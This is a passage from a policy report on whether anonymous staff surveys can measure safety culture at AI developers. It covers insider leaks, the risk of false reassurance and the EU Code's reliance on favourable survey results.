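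Managers may also learn from a survey about worries that would otherwise reach them through the press. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported such fears at the two companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. An anonymous survey of all staff could show whether 2% or 60% of them agree, which leaks cannot show because they come from people willing to take a risk.

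A developer that delays its first survey also loses validation data, because it can't go back later and ask what staff thought in 2026. Incident records from years without a survey can never be used to check whether survey scores predict incidents.

The argument against using these surveys is that a good score may reassure people who ought to stay worried. Davis-Besse's staff gave their most favorable answers a few weeks before the corrosion was discovered. The danger may be greater at AI developers, though both reasons for thinking so are inferences. First, many people join these companies because they care about AI safety, so they may strongly agree with statements about its importance whether their company is careful or reckless. Second, the staff average is weak evidence about the executives. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring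 public messages that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects more broadly to treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. In its account, culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior operator overruling a senior one, but does not carry out those actions. By that reasoning, a company could survey its staff every quarter and still have nobody with the authority to stop a launch.

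The EU Code makes false reassurance more likely, because its example counts only a favourable survey result as a sign of a healthy culture. A company that runs three surveys and cites the best one would appear to satisfy it. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking any company that cites a survey to supply the questions, the response rate and the results of every round. Until somebody has tested the scores against later events, the office could reasonably follow up a poor result and give no credit for a good one.
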